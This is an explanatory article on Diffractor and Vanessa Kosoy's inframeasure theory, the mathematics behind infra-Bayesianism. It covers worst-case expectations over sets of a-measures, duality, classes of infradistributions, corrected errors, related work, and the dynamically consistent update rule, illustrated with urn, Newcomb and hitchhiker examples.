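# Inframeasure theory and domain theory: Diffractor's mathematics for infra-Bayesianism

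## Why a single probability distribution may not be enough

Inframeasure theory generalizes probability theory. It describes an uncertain situation with a set of weighted distributions, each paired with a guaranteed amount of utility, instead of the single probability distribution a Bayesian would use. The value of an option is the lowest value that any member of the set gives it. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the theory in a series of online posts in 2020 and 2021. It supplies the mathematics for infra-Bayesianism, their theory of how an agent can learn and act when none of its hypotheses about the world is true.

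### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the possible observations, so the agent can use Bayes' rule to update the hypotheses' probabilities after each observation. If the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero and the agent keeps to one policy, the merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions come to match the true probabilities of what it will observe.

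Nonrealizability means that the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The theorem then no longer applies, and the outcome varies from case to case. A later introduction to the subject, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the agent assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip, by Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the agent's hypotheses are all false, but its forecast still settles at 1/2, the best forecast any of them could give.

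Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the third run, the agent has seen 5 heads in 7 flips and gives heads a probability of 6/9, or 2/3, just before 8 tails in a row. Its probability of heads is 2/3 again at the end of every later run of heads. At the ends of successive runs of tails, the probability approaches 1/3, each time just before a longer run of heads. The forecast swings between these values for ever, and each stretch of bad forecasts lasts longer than the one before.

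Adding hypotheses cannot fix this, because any rule that computes a probability for the next bit from the bits so far predicts some sequence badly. One such sequence has a 1 wherever the rule gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and a 0 everywhere else. However much data the rule has, it never gives the actual next bit of this sequence a probability above 1/2. Computing the sequence takes only slightly more work than running the rule.

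The real world is harder than that sequence. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that a general agent's environment is the whole world, which includes the agent itself and possibly more complex agents. An agent with a perfect model of itself could look up its own next action and do the opposite. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because they can work only with simple hypotheses, and so they give probability one to something false.

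Learning theory has results for nonrealizable settings, but they mostly concern prediction from data rather than reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect its observations and rewards. For Bayesian inference, the best result Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy found in their literature search requires the environment to be ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy considers this unrealistic because a physical system that has settled in this way is in equilibrium, and nothing interesting happens in it any more.

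### A hypothesis about half the bits

The alternative is to let a hypothesis be incomplete. Suppose an agent observes an infinite sequence of bits x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the agent can represent. For instance, they might record which computer programs eventually halt, which no program can compute in general.

A Bayesian who has noticed the zeros still has to assign probabilities to the odd bits. Treating them as tosses of a fair coin means being certain that half of them will be 1 in the long run and that nobody can guess them better than chance. Spreading the prior over many theories of the odd bits does not help. When Filan asked Kosoy about this, she answered that an average of distributions is again a single distribution, with definite predictions for every bit.

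The hypothesis "even bits are 0, odd bits are anything" is instead a set of distributions:

C = { μ : μ(x₂ₖ = 0) = 1 for every k ≥ 1 }

C contains the fair-coin distribution, the distribution that assigns probability 1 to all zeros, and the one that assigns probability 1 to the uncomputable halting sequence, although the agent could never write that last one down. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For example, if two distributions both assign probability 1 to zeros at the even places, so does their average. The set is also closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

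Suppose an agent with such a hypothesis fixes its guesses for the first 100 bits in advance and is scored by the share it gets right. If it guesses 0 at every even place, it gets those 50 bits right under every member of C. Whatever it guesses at the odd places, some member of C assigns probability 1 to the opposite bits, so its worst-case score is exactly 1/2. Each 1 it guesses at an even place lowers that score by 1/100. An agent that maximizes its worst-case score therefore uses the pattern it knows and is indifferent among guesses for the odd bits. If some of those guesses turn out to be right, it scores more than 1/2.

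This figure holds only if the guesses are deterministic. An agent that tossed a private fair coin for each odd place would expect to get half of those right too, for a score of 3/4. Diffractor and Vanessa use deterministic policies throughout, partly because a private coin requires a source of randomness that the rest of the world cannot read or influence. If an agent does have a random number generator, the generator can be modelled as part of the environment, possibly a biased or insecure part.

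In the scheme Kosoy described to Filan, the agent holds a prior over many such sets instead of committing to one. Each set represents a hypothesis, such as "even bits are 0," "even bits are 1," or "each bit differs from the next." The agent assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open, then averages these worst-case values, weighted by the prior.

### Expectation by worst case

To make this precise it helps to look at probability from a slightly unusual side. A measure assigns a non-negative size to sets of outcomes, in such a way that the sizes of disjoint sets add up. A probability distribution μ is a measure with total size 1. Its main use is to take a function f on outcomes, such as a utility function, and return the expected value μ(f), which for finitely many outcomes is the sum of μ(x)f(x) over all x. A rule that takes in a function and gives back a number is a functional,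 and the functional that belongs to a probability distribution has three properties:

- It is monotone: if f(x) ≤ g(x) for every outcome x, then μ(f) ≤ μ(g).
- It is linear: μ(af + bg) = aμ(f) + bμ(g) for all numbers a and b.
- It sends the constant function 1 to the number 1.

Conversely, on the well-behaved (compact) spaces where the theory begins, every functional on continuous functions with these properties is the expectation under exactly one probability distribution, so one can treat the functional as the basic object and the distribution as a way of describing it.

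For a closed convex set C of distributions, the worst-case rule defines the expectation as

E(f) = min { μ(f) : μ in C }

and the agent picks the option whose E is highest. The posts personify the minimum as "Murphy", an imagined adversary who chooses the worst member of the set. Murphy chooses among distributions and not among outcomes. A ticket that pays 1 on the toss of a known fair coin is worth 1/2 under this rule, even though its worst outcome is 0.

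This expectation is still monotone and maps the constant function 1 to 1, but it is no longer linear. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.3 and 0.6, and consider bets that pay 1 if they win and 0 otherwise.

| Bet | Expected value if the chance of rain is 0.3 | Expected value if it is 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Dry | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
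| Both together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bets are worth 0.3 and 0.4 separately, a total of 0.7, but they are worth 1 together because one of them must win. The totals differ because the low estimate for the rain bet assumes a 0.3 chance of rain, while the low estimate for the dry-weather bet assumes a 0.6 chance of rain, and the chance of rain can't be both. A Bayesian who averaged evenly over the interval would price the bets at 0.45 and 0.55, which already sum to 1, so holding both would add no value.

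The general property is concavity. For any functions f and g and any p between 0 and 1,

E(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ pE(f) + (1 − p)E(g)

The proof is that each μ in C gives the mixture the value pμ(f) + (1 − p)μ(g), which is at least pE(f) + (1 − p)E(g), so the lowest of these values is too. Half a stake on rain and half on dry weather is worth 0.5, while the two bets taken separately average 0.35. Hedging can raise the value above the average in this way under this rule, but never under a linear expectation. The functional also determines the set. The value of the bet on rain is the lower limit, 0.3, and 1 minus the value of the bet on dry weather is the upper limit, 0.6. A duality theorem extends this correspondence between sets and functionals to the theory's more general sets, whose members carry weights and guaranteed utility.

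### A bet that every single distribution recommends

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a thought experiment in which the rule changes what an agent does. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each combination of true answers is equally likely. Omega, an agent who knows the answers and can predict its opponent, chooses which question to ask. The opponent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

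Bob, a Bayesian, has one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Whichever question Omega asks, that distribution must give either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2, so Bob always expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 and takes the bet. But his planned answers are both correct only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega asks a question he will get wrong, so his true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round.

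Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, uses the set of all joint distributions that agree on the answers, which leaves Omega's choice open. For every plan that includes a bet, the set contains a distribution in which Omega picks the question that hurts her. Declining is worth exactly 0, so she declines.

The essay calls Bob's position a Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees a loss. That is slightly too strong, because he still wins one round in four and is sure to lose only in the long run. The example also depends on Omega's foresight. If Bob chose his answers with a coin that Omega could not predict, he would be right half the time and make his five cents. He could also drop the assumption that his answer does not affect which answer is true. The example does show that no single distribution, however cautious, can express "I do not know how the question was chosen" in a way that leads Bob to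 decline.

### Earlier work on sets of distributions

Sets of distributions have a long history under the name of imprecise probability. In a 1991 book, Peter Walley set out a theory of lower previsions. A gamble's lower prevision is its worst-case expectation, interpreted as the most an agent would pay for it. With the rain interval above, the agent would buy the bet on rain at up to 0.3, sell it at 0.6 or more, and do neither in between. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including a preference for hedging, chooses as if maximizing the worst-case expected utility over a convex set of priors. Shige Peng's theory of nonlinear expectations has analogues of many classical results in probability and is used in mathematical finance.

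Appel and Kosoy report that they found this literature after working out the ideas for themselves, though Kosoy said in her interview with Filan that she had vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began and had read little about it. They claim two things as new, but not the convex set itself. The first is the additional data attached to each distribution, which lets beliefs change with evidence without contradicting earlier plans, and the second is the link to reinforcement learning. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, describes infradistributions as a generalization of the convex sets of imprecise probability, which in turn generalize single distributions.

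### The three posts and their thesis

"Basic Inframeasure Theory" (27 August 2020) defines the sets, proves the duality between sets and functionals, and gives the rule for updating. "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" (December 2020) extends the definitions to spaces such as the real line, sorts infradistributions into types, and adds products, conditional beliefs, distances and entropy. "Inframeasures and Domain Theory" (28 March 2021) applies the construction to the data types of programming languages.

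Diffractor (Alex Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy credit Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems in the 2020 work, and Appel with writing it up and turning proof sketches into proofs. Kosoy gives Appel virtually all the credit for the domain theory post and claims little more than the proof of one proposition. Both now consider the original sequence's notation obsolete and recommend Brittany Gelb's "Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism" to newcomers.

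The thesis of this work is that inframeasures are the right generalization of probability for agents none of whose hypotheses is true. Most of the argument for it is in the introduction to the sequence, not the three technical posts. In the introduction, Diffractor and Vanessa present the approach as a way "to solve the problem of prior misspecification" and name three requirements for it. Updating on an observation should never reverse the agent's earlier preference between policies. Two hypotheses that always lead to the same valuations should count as one. The framework should be able to express decision problems in which the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions.

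Newcomb's problem is the standard example of such an environment. Omega offers the agent two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If a hypothesis allows either prediction whatever the agent does, the worst case is that the second box is empty. Taking that box alone is then worth $0 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes both and gets $1,000.

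The infra-Bayesian remedy, the "Nirvana trick", adds a rule that a false prediction leads to infinite reward. Omega does not make mistakes, so no observation can refute the rule. Because a false prediction can never be the worst case under this rule, taking one box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one. The trick works only where a mistaken prediction could be detected. As Kosoy told Filan, it fails if the boxes are transparent and Omega's choice depends on what the agent would do on seeing the million. If Omega wrongly predicted that the agent would then take both boxes, it would leave the box empty, and the agent would never see the million and so could not show that the prediction was false.

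An optimistic agent that took the best case over the same set, with an infinite penalty for false predictions, would also take one box in Newcomb's problem, so success there is not by itself a reason to use the worst case. The minimum is preferable because it is a lower bound on the agent's expected utility in every environment in the set, whereas the maximum doesn't guarantee any level of utility in a particular environment.

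None of the three posts proves that inframeasures are the only objects that meet the requirements. They prove only that the representation is unique, meaning that two different sets in standard form always assign different values to some function. Gilboa and Schmeidler had derived the worst-case rule for plain convex sets from axioms about preference, but the posts contain no such derivation for sets with weights and guaranteed utility. Kosoy has described an unpublished theorem that comes closer. Under mild assumptions, given a scale of increasingly strong demands on a policy, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which the best policy is the one that meets the strongest demand possible. Such a result would show that the framework can express almost any guarantee, but it would not rule out that a different framework could do the same.

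## Building an infradistribution and checking it

### From a-measures to a standard form

The sets in the examples so far contained only probability distributions, but inframeasure theory builds its sets from a-measures. Each of these, written (m, b), combines a measure m, whose total size need not be 1, with a nonnegative number b, interpreted as guaranteed utility. An a-measure assigns a utility function f the value m(f) + b. The measure m can also be written as λμ, where μ is a probability distribution and λ is the total size. The theory needs b for updating, where it stores the utility the agent would have had if the observation had not occurred.

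The construction begins with a space of outcomes. "Basic Inframeasure Theory" asks for a compact metric space, such as a finite set, the interval from 0 to 1 or the set of infinite bit sequences. Its utility functions are the continuous functions on that space with values between 0 and 1. Take the space {rain, dry} and two a-measures:

M₁ = (0.5 on rain, b = 0.2)

M₂ = (0.4 on dry, b = 0.4)

The expectation is again the worst case over the set:

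E(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in the set } = min { 0.5 f(rain) + 0.2, 0.4 f(dry) + 0.4 }

Many other sets give the same values, and the theory's second requirement is that they all count as one hypothesis. The solution is to enlarge the set until it contains every point that can be added without changing E. The first points to add are limits and weighted averages. The midpoint of M₁ and M₂, with 0.25 on rain, 0.2 on dry and b = 0.3, gives each f the average of their values, which is never below the lower one. The closed convex hull of the set, here the line segment from M₁ to M₂, therefore has the same E.

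The next step, upper completion, adds every point that is the sum of a member of the set and an sa-measure. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may have negative parts, provided b is at least the total size of those parts. Since f never exceeds 1, the negative parts lower the value by at most b, so an sa-measure has a value of at least 0 for every f. Adding one to a member therefore never lowers the member's value, and the worst case over the set stays the same. For example, M₁ plus (−0.5 on rain, b = 0.5) is (0, 0.7), which has value 0.7 for every f, while the value of M₁ is at most 0.7. Diffractor proves that for a closed convex set this step adds every point that can be added without lowering any expectation.

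A minimal point is a member that is not the sum of another member and a nonzero sa-measure, so the completion could not have added it. In the example, the minimal points are the points of the segment from M₁ to M₂. Every member of the completed set is the sum of a minimal point and an sa-measure, possibly zero, so the minimal points determine E. Conversely, E determines the minimal points, so the standard form is unique.

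The set must meet two further conditions to be an inframeasure. First, its minimal points must be a-measures, which have no negative parts. This rules out minimal points like the sa-measure with 1 on rain, −0.5 on dry and b = 0.5, which gives f the value f(rain) − 0.5 f(dry) + 0.5, so that a higher payoff in dry weather would make the agent worse off. Second, E must be uniformly continuous, meaning that a small enough change in f changes E(f) by very little, whatever the starting f.

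Normalization then turns the inframeasure into an infradistribution, for which E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1:

(m, b) → (m, b − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0))

Here E(0) = 0.2 and E(1) = 0.7. The two a-measures become (1 on rain, b = 0) and (0.8 on dry, b = 0.4), and the expectation becomes

E(f) = min { f(rain), 0.8 f(dry) + 0.4 }

A bet that pays 1 if it rains is worth min { 1, 0.4 } = 0.4. A bet on dry weather is worth 0, because the first a-measure assigns all its weight to rain and adds no guaranteed payoff. Before normalization the two bets were worth 0.4 and 0.2. Normalizing subtracts 0.2 from every value and doubles the result, so it never changes which option is best.

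The division fails when E(0) = E(1), so the values cannot be rescaled. Since E is monotone, it then gives every function the same value b, and the only minimal point is (0, b). This would happen if the original set also contained (0, 0.1), because every option would then be worth 0.1 and the agent's choices would not affect the worst case. Bayesian updating fails in the same way on an event of probability 0.

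### Why the set and the functional determine each other

With a single outcome, one can draw the correspondence on paper. A utility function is a number t between 0 and 1, the functional is a curve h(t), and an a-measure (λ, b) is the straight line λt + b. The worst case over a set of a-measures is the height of the lowest line at each t. As t grows, the lowest line can only be replaced by a flatter one, so the curve is concave. Conversely, the lines that lie on or above a concave curve determine it, because at each point some of them come arbitrarily close to it. For the curve h(t) = √t, the lines that touch it are λt + 1/(4λ), with λ at least 1/2.

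With more outcomes the lines become hyperplanes, and the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that there are enough of them. The set belonging to a functional h is

H = { (m, b) : b ≥ sup over f of [h(f) − m(f)] }

In other words, (m, b) belongs to H if m(f) + b is at least h(f) for every f. The supremum is a form of the Legendre–Fenchel transform, so the posts call the theorem "LF-duality". In the weather example, the supremum for the measure with 0.8 on dry is 0.4, the same b that measure had before.

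By the theorem, going from a set to its functional and back returns the same set, and the functionals of infradistributions are exactly those that are concave, monotone, uniformly continuous and normalized. The conditions on the set match those on the functional. Monotonicity corresponds to minimal points without negative parts. An upper bound on λ corresponds to the Lipschitz condition, under which h(f) changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in f. The curve √t is uniformly continuous but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near 0.

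Some operations are much easier in one form than the other. To combine hypotheses with a prior, one averages their functionals, weighted by the prior. If an agent gives probability 1/2 to the weather example and 1/2 to a known 50% chance of rain, it values the bet on rain at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. In the set form, one has to consider every way of choosing one member from each set and average each selection with the prior's weights. Duality guarantees that the two calculations agree.

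### Classes of infradistributions

"Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" sorts infradistributions by their minimal points (λμ, b). In the table, a is any nonnegative number and c is any constant.

| Class | Minimal points | Property of the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | h(af) = a h(f) |
| 1-Lipschitz | λ ≤ 1 | h(f) and h(g) differ by no more than the largest difference between f and g |
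| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(af + c) = a h(f) + c |
| Sharp | All probability distributions on a compact set C | h(f) = the minimum of f on C |

A homogeneous infradistribution has no guaranteed utility. If λ is below 1, one can read the missing weight as the chance that the situation never arises, but weights above 1 cannot be read this way. In the cohomogeneous case, the agent receives the full utility of 1 if the situation does not arise.

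Any two of homogeneity, cohomogeneity and C-additivity imply crispness, by arithmetic on λ and b. Homogeneity and the 1-Lipschitz property together also imply it, because normalization requires λ + b to be at least 1. The interval of rain chances from 0.3 to 0.6 is crisp. The hypothesis "even bits are 0, odd bits are anything" is both crisp and sharp, because it consists of every distribution on the compact set of sequences with zeros at the even places. For a sharp infradistribution, the worst distribution is no worse than the worst single outcome.

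Crispness lets an agent take constants and positive factors out of an expectation. Suppose it has earned 0.2, discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, and values its prospects at 0.5. Its total is then 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, so it can plan one step at a time without recalculating the worst case for its whole history. This can fail without crispness, as in the weather example. Halving the stake on the rain bet leaves its value at min { 0.5, 0.4 } = 0.4, the same as for the full stake, and adding 0.5 to the half stake raises its value to 0.8, not 0.9. However, crispness is restrictive, and updating generally doesn't preserve it.

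### Three choices and what they cost

The December post required an infradistribution to value all bounded continuous functions, instead of only continuous functions with values in [0,1]. Diffractor had spent a month trying to make the narrower version work well with operations such as intersecting two sets of beliefs, and gave up. The wider version also distinguishes cases that the narrower one does not. In the weather example, each constant c in [0,1] gets the value c, even though the example is not C-additive. The constant 3 shows the failure, because it gets the value min { 3, 2.8 } = 2.8 instead of 3.

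The normalization also becomes less natural. The constant functions 0 and 1 are the worst and best functions into [0,1], but there is no best bounded function, so fixing the value assigned to the constant function 1 is largely a convention. The theory now separates some hypotheses that an agent with utilities in [0,1] would always treat alike, although one of its requirements was to merge such hypotheses.

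The range of the functions also determines what the completion can add. In a comment on the August post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked why it used sa-measures if the minimal points had to be a-measures. Diffractor replied that adding an sa-measure to an a-measure can produce another a-measure with higher values throughout, which adding an a-measure could never produce. The step from M₁ to (0, 0.7) is an example, since it takes weight away from rain. That step is harmless only if f(rain) is at most 1. At f(rain) = 2, M₁ is worth 1.2 and (0, 0.7) is still worth 0.7, so adding the new point would lower the expectation. If f can take any non-negative value, the completion can add only a-measures, and if f can also be negative, it can only increase b. The December version therefore doesn't use sa-measures. Diffractor recalled that he and Kosoy had changed their minds roughly three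 times about which completion to use.

The third choice is the type of space. The natural numbers and the real line are not compact, so the December post moves to Polish spaces, which have a complete metric and a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point. To make up for the loss of compactness, it adds a condition called compact almost-support. For every ε > 0 there must be a compact set C such that, if two functions agree on C, their expectations differ by at most ε times the largest difference between the functions. Every ordinary probability distribution on a Polish space meets this condition, because a large enough compact set contains all but ε of its probability.

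*LBIT Proofs 1*, the first proof section of the December post, has a lemma showing how this replaces compactness. Suppose C is such a set for ε₁, and f and g differ by at most ε₂ on C and by at most d anywhere. If h has Lipschitz constant λ, then h(f) and h(g) differ by at most λε₂ + ε₁d. The proof compares f and g with a third function that equals g on C and stays within ε₂ of f everywhere. The printed lemma swaps ε₁ and ε₂, giving the bound λε₁ + ε₂d. This fails for an ordinary distribution on a compact space, where one can take C to be the whole space and ε₁ = 0. If f exceeds g by 0.1 everywhere, the printed bound is 0.01, but the expectations differ by 0.1.

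Under the December definition, complete ignorance about a natural number is not an infradistribution, because it violates compact almost-support. An agent that knows nothing about a natural number n would use E(f) = inf f(n), the worst case over all numbers. Compact sets of natural numbers are finite, so each is contained in the numbers up to some N. The constant function 1 and a function that is 1 up to N and 0 afterwards agree on that set, but E is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

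### Two errors and their repair

The August post originally measured the distance between measures with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm, which compares their expectations only for functions of limited size and slope. In 2024 a commenter, harfe, pointed out that this made the post's first proposition false, because the map from (m, b) to m(f) + b need not be continuous. The counterexample was the cube root function on the interval from 0 to 1. A measure with weight n at 1/n³ and weight −n at 0 has norm at most n × 1/n³ = 1/n², which shrinks to 0 as n grows, but the expectation of the cube root is n × 1/n = 1 for every n. harfe noted that the map should still be continuous on the set of sa-measures. In this example, b would have to be at least n, so the sa-measures could not converge.

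The post now uses the weak topology, in which measures converge when the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges, so the proposition holds by definition. The separating hyperplanes still exist in this topology. It also suits nonrealizability, because a sequence of hypotheses can converge to the truth without any of them matching it exactly, provided their predictions stay accurate for longer and longer before going wrong.

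The second error, which Diffractor found himself, concerned duality on non-compact spaces. On the natural numbers, let h(f) be the limit inferior of f(n), the lowest value that f keeps returning to or approaching as n grows. This functional is concave, monotone, 1-Lipschitz and normalized, but no set of a-measures represents it. To see why, let fₙ be 0 on the numbers up to n and 1 afterwards, so h(fₙ) = 1. If a set did represent h, every a-measure (m, b) in it would satisfy m(fₙ) + b ≥ 1 for every n. Since m(fₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows, b would have to be at least 1. The set would then give h(0) ≥ 1, but h(0) is 0.

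The example refutes the broader claim that the four properties are sufficient by themselves. It is consistent with the December post's version of the duality theorem, which also requires compact almost-support. The limit inferior lacks this property because the constant 0 and fₙ agree up to n, but the limit inferior is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The example also exposed a fault in the proof, where Diffractor had applied the Hahn–Banach theorem in the wrong topology for bounded functions. In that topology, a hyperplane may correspond to a measure that is only finitely additive. Such a measure can assign 0 to every single number and 1 to the whole set.

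The missing condition was continuity from above, which requires that if continuous functions decrease pointwise to a continuous function f, their expectations decrease to h(f). Diffractor's later post on topology states that a concave, monotone, 1-Lipschitz functional with h(0) ≥ 0 comes from a set of a-measures exactly when it has this property, which he calls "Antiscott-continuity". Narrower and narrower spikes of height 1 around a point of the real line show why the decrease has to be pointwise. The largest continuous function below all of them is 0, but a distribution concentrated at that point gives every spike the value 1. On a compact space, continuity from above is automatic because a pointwise decrease to a continuous limit is also uniform (Dini's theorem), so this problem did not affect the August theorem.

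Continuity from below, the same condition for increasing functions, keeps the set of a-measures small in a suitable sense. Having both continuity conditions is equivalent to a looser form of compact almost-support, in which C may depend on how large the functions are. The December condition is stricter, so its duality theorem still holds, with a new proof. The looser form also allows some beliefs that the December condition excluded, such as E(f) = inf [f(n) + n], in which n can be any natural number but larger ones have more guaranteed utility, though it still excludes complete ignorance. The proofs run to 115 pages, and Diffractor offered them on request instead of publishing them with the post.

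### Earlier theories with a guaranteed term

Part of the extra data that Appel and Kosoy claimed as new, the b term, was already in use elsewhere. In 2002 the financial mathematicians Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied introduced convex risk measures, which assign to a financial position X the capital ρ(X) needed to make it acceptable. With the sign reversed, these have the form

−ρ(X) = inf over Q of [E_Q(X) + α(Q)]

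Here Q ranges over probability distributions, and α(Q) is a penalty that makes some of them count for less. If the smallest penalty is 0, α(Q) plays the same role as b, and −ρ is a C-additive infradistribution, provided that some technical conditions on the space and continuity also hold.

The same formula had already appeared in two other fields. Renato Pelessoni and Paolo Vicig introduced it into imprecise probability in 2003 as convex previsions, which generalize Walley's lower previsions. In economics, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini showed in 2006 that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if ranking each option by the minimum, over probability distributions, of its expected utility plus a penalty that depends on the distribution. They called such preferences variational. Their theorem extends Gilboa and Schmeidler's from crisp sets to the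 C-additive class, so it supplies part of the axiomatic derivation missing from the posts.

Work on risk measures had gone further in two respects. In 2009, to deal with uncertain interest rates, Nicole El Karoui and Claudia Ravanelli allowed measures with a total size below 1, which covers the λ ≤ 1 case. Föllmer and Schied's textbook *Stochastic Finance* already uses continuity from above, the condition missing from the 2020 duality argument, to decide when countably additive distributions are enough to represent a convex risk measure.

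None of these works uses weights above 1, or uses λ and b together to carry an agent's earlier plans through an update.

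## Updating on evidence, and learning when every hypothesis is wrong

### An urn that reverses a plan

The simplest way for an agent with a set of distributions to learn from an observation is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. But the agent may then abandon its own plan after seeing something the plan already allowed for.

The standard example extends an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) describes the original finding that people usually pay less for a bet on an urn of unknown composition than for the same bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, whichever colour they bet on. No prior explains this, because under any prior the values of the red and black bets on one urn add up to the full prize.

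In the dynamic version there is one urn with balls of three colours. A third of the balls are red, an unknown fraction x between 0 and 2/3 are black, and the remaining 2/3 − x are yellow. A ball is drawn at random, and the agent first learns whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1 whatever bet it had planned. If not, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 if that bet is correct.

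If the agent plans to bet on black, it wins on black or yellow, which has a chance of 2/3 for every x. If it plans to bet on red, it wins on red or yellow, which has a chance of 1 − x and could be as low as 1/3, so it plans to bet on black.

The agent now learns that the ball is not yellow. Bayes' rule, applied to each distribution, gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + x), which is 1 if there are no black balls and 1/3 if there are no yellow ones. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The worst cases are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to red, even though it would have paid beforehand to prevent the switch.

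The switch happens because conditioning throws away a compensation. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, and yellow pays.

### The update rule

The rule in the August post keeps track of that compensation. It uses two functions besides the expectation functional h. The likelihood L(x) is the probability that outcome x would produce the observation, so for a plain yes-or-no event it is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. The off-event utility g(x) is what the agent would have received at x if the observation had not occurred. The updated value of f is

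h(f | L, g) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)]

The function Lf + (1 − L)g equals f where the observation was certain and g where it was impossible. The rule applies the original h to this function, then normalizes the result.

For a single distribution μ, expectation is linear, so μ(Lf + (1 − L)g) splits into μ(Lf) + μ((1 − L)g). The g terms cancel, leaving μ(Lf)/μ(L), which is Bayes' rule. For a set, the worst case of a sum need not be the sum of the worst cases, so g stays in the formula. These are the values for the urn with three different payoffs on yellow:

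| Payoff on yellow (g) | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black | Red after the update | Black after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The updated agent always ranks bets, or any other plans, as it did when planning, because the update subtracts the same number from every plan's value and divides by the same positive number. Economists call this property dynamic consistency. It is guaranteed only if g is the payoff the agent would actually have had, so an agent that forgets what it would have won on yellow may rank the bets differently after updating. Like normalization, the update fails if the denominator is 0.

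In the set form, the update cuts each distribution down to the part that fits the observation and adds its expected off-event payoff to b. With g = 1, the urn's distributions become the a-measures

(1/3 on red, x on black; b = 2/3 − x)

For the urn without black balls, b is 2/3, so a bet on black is still worth 2/3. Leaving out b would lower the worst-case value of that bet to 0.

With g = 1, a well-chosen set of ordinary probability distributions could replace this belief, as long as payoffs stay between 0 and 1. The worst case is then always x = 2/3, and the agent bets as if red had probability 1/3 and black 2/3. With g = 0, it bets as if the ball were certainly red. But with g = 1/2, no set of probability distributions would work. The two extreme a-measures after normalization are (1/2 on red, 1 on black; b = 0) and (1/2 on red; b = 1/2). Both value a sure payoff of 1/2 at 3/4, whereas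 any set of probability distributions would value it at 1/2. The first also has a total weight of 3/2, so this belief needs both guaranteed utility and weights above 1.

### Which off-event utility to use

For an agent that doesn't care what happens if the observation fails to occur, the December post recommends g = 1, although g = 0 looks natural because it gives the closest formal parallel to ordinary conditioning. With g = 0, missing the observation is the worst possible result, so the worst case tends to be a distribution that made the observation unlikely. In the urn this is x = 0, where "not yellow" had a chance of only 1/3, so the agent concentrates on a possibility that its evidence counts against. With g = 1, missing the observation is the best result, so the worst case tends to be a distribution that made the observation likely. In the urn this is x = 2/3, where "not yellow" was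 certain.

The weights also matter when the agent's policy affects what it is likely to see. Diffractor worked through Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who predicts people with 99% accuracy will rescue the traveller only if he expects to be paid on reaching the city. Suppose dying is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. A traveller who reaches the city and conditions on being alive compares 0.4 with 0.5 and refuses to pay. The infra-Bayesian update with g = 0 keeps the weight on survival, which is 0.99 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. Paying is then worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The update rescales both values in the same way, so the traveller pays.

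Many decision theorists would reject this result because they accept consequentialism, the principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice, and the traveller is already safe. In the urn example, an agent with worst-case preferences can't satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, and economists have tried several ways to resolve this. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) keep both principles by allowing only sets of distributions for which the two never conflict. To meet their condition, the urn's set would have to expand to include distributions that give red any chance from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows the chance is 1/3.

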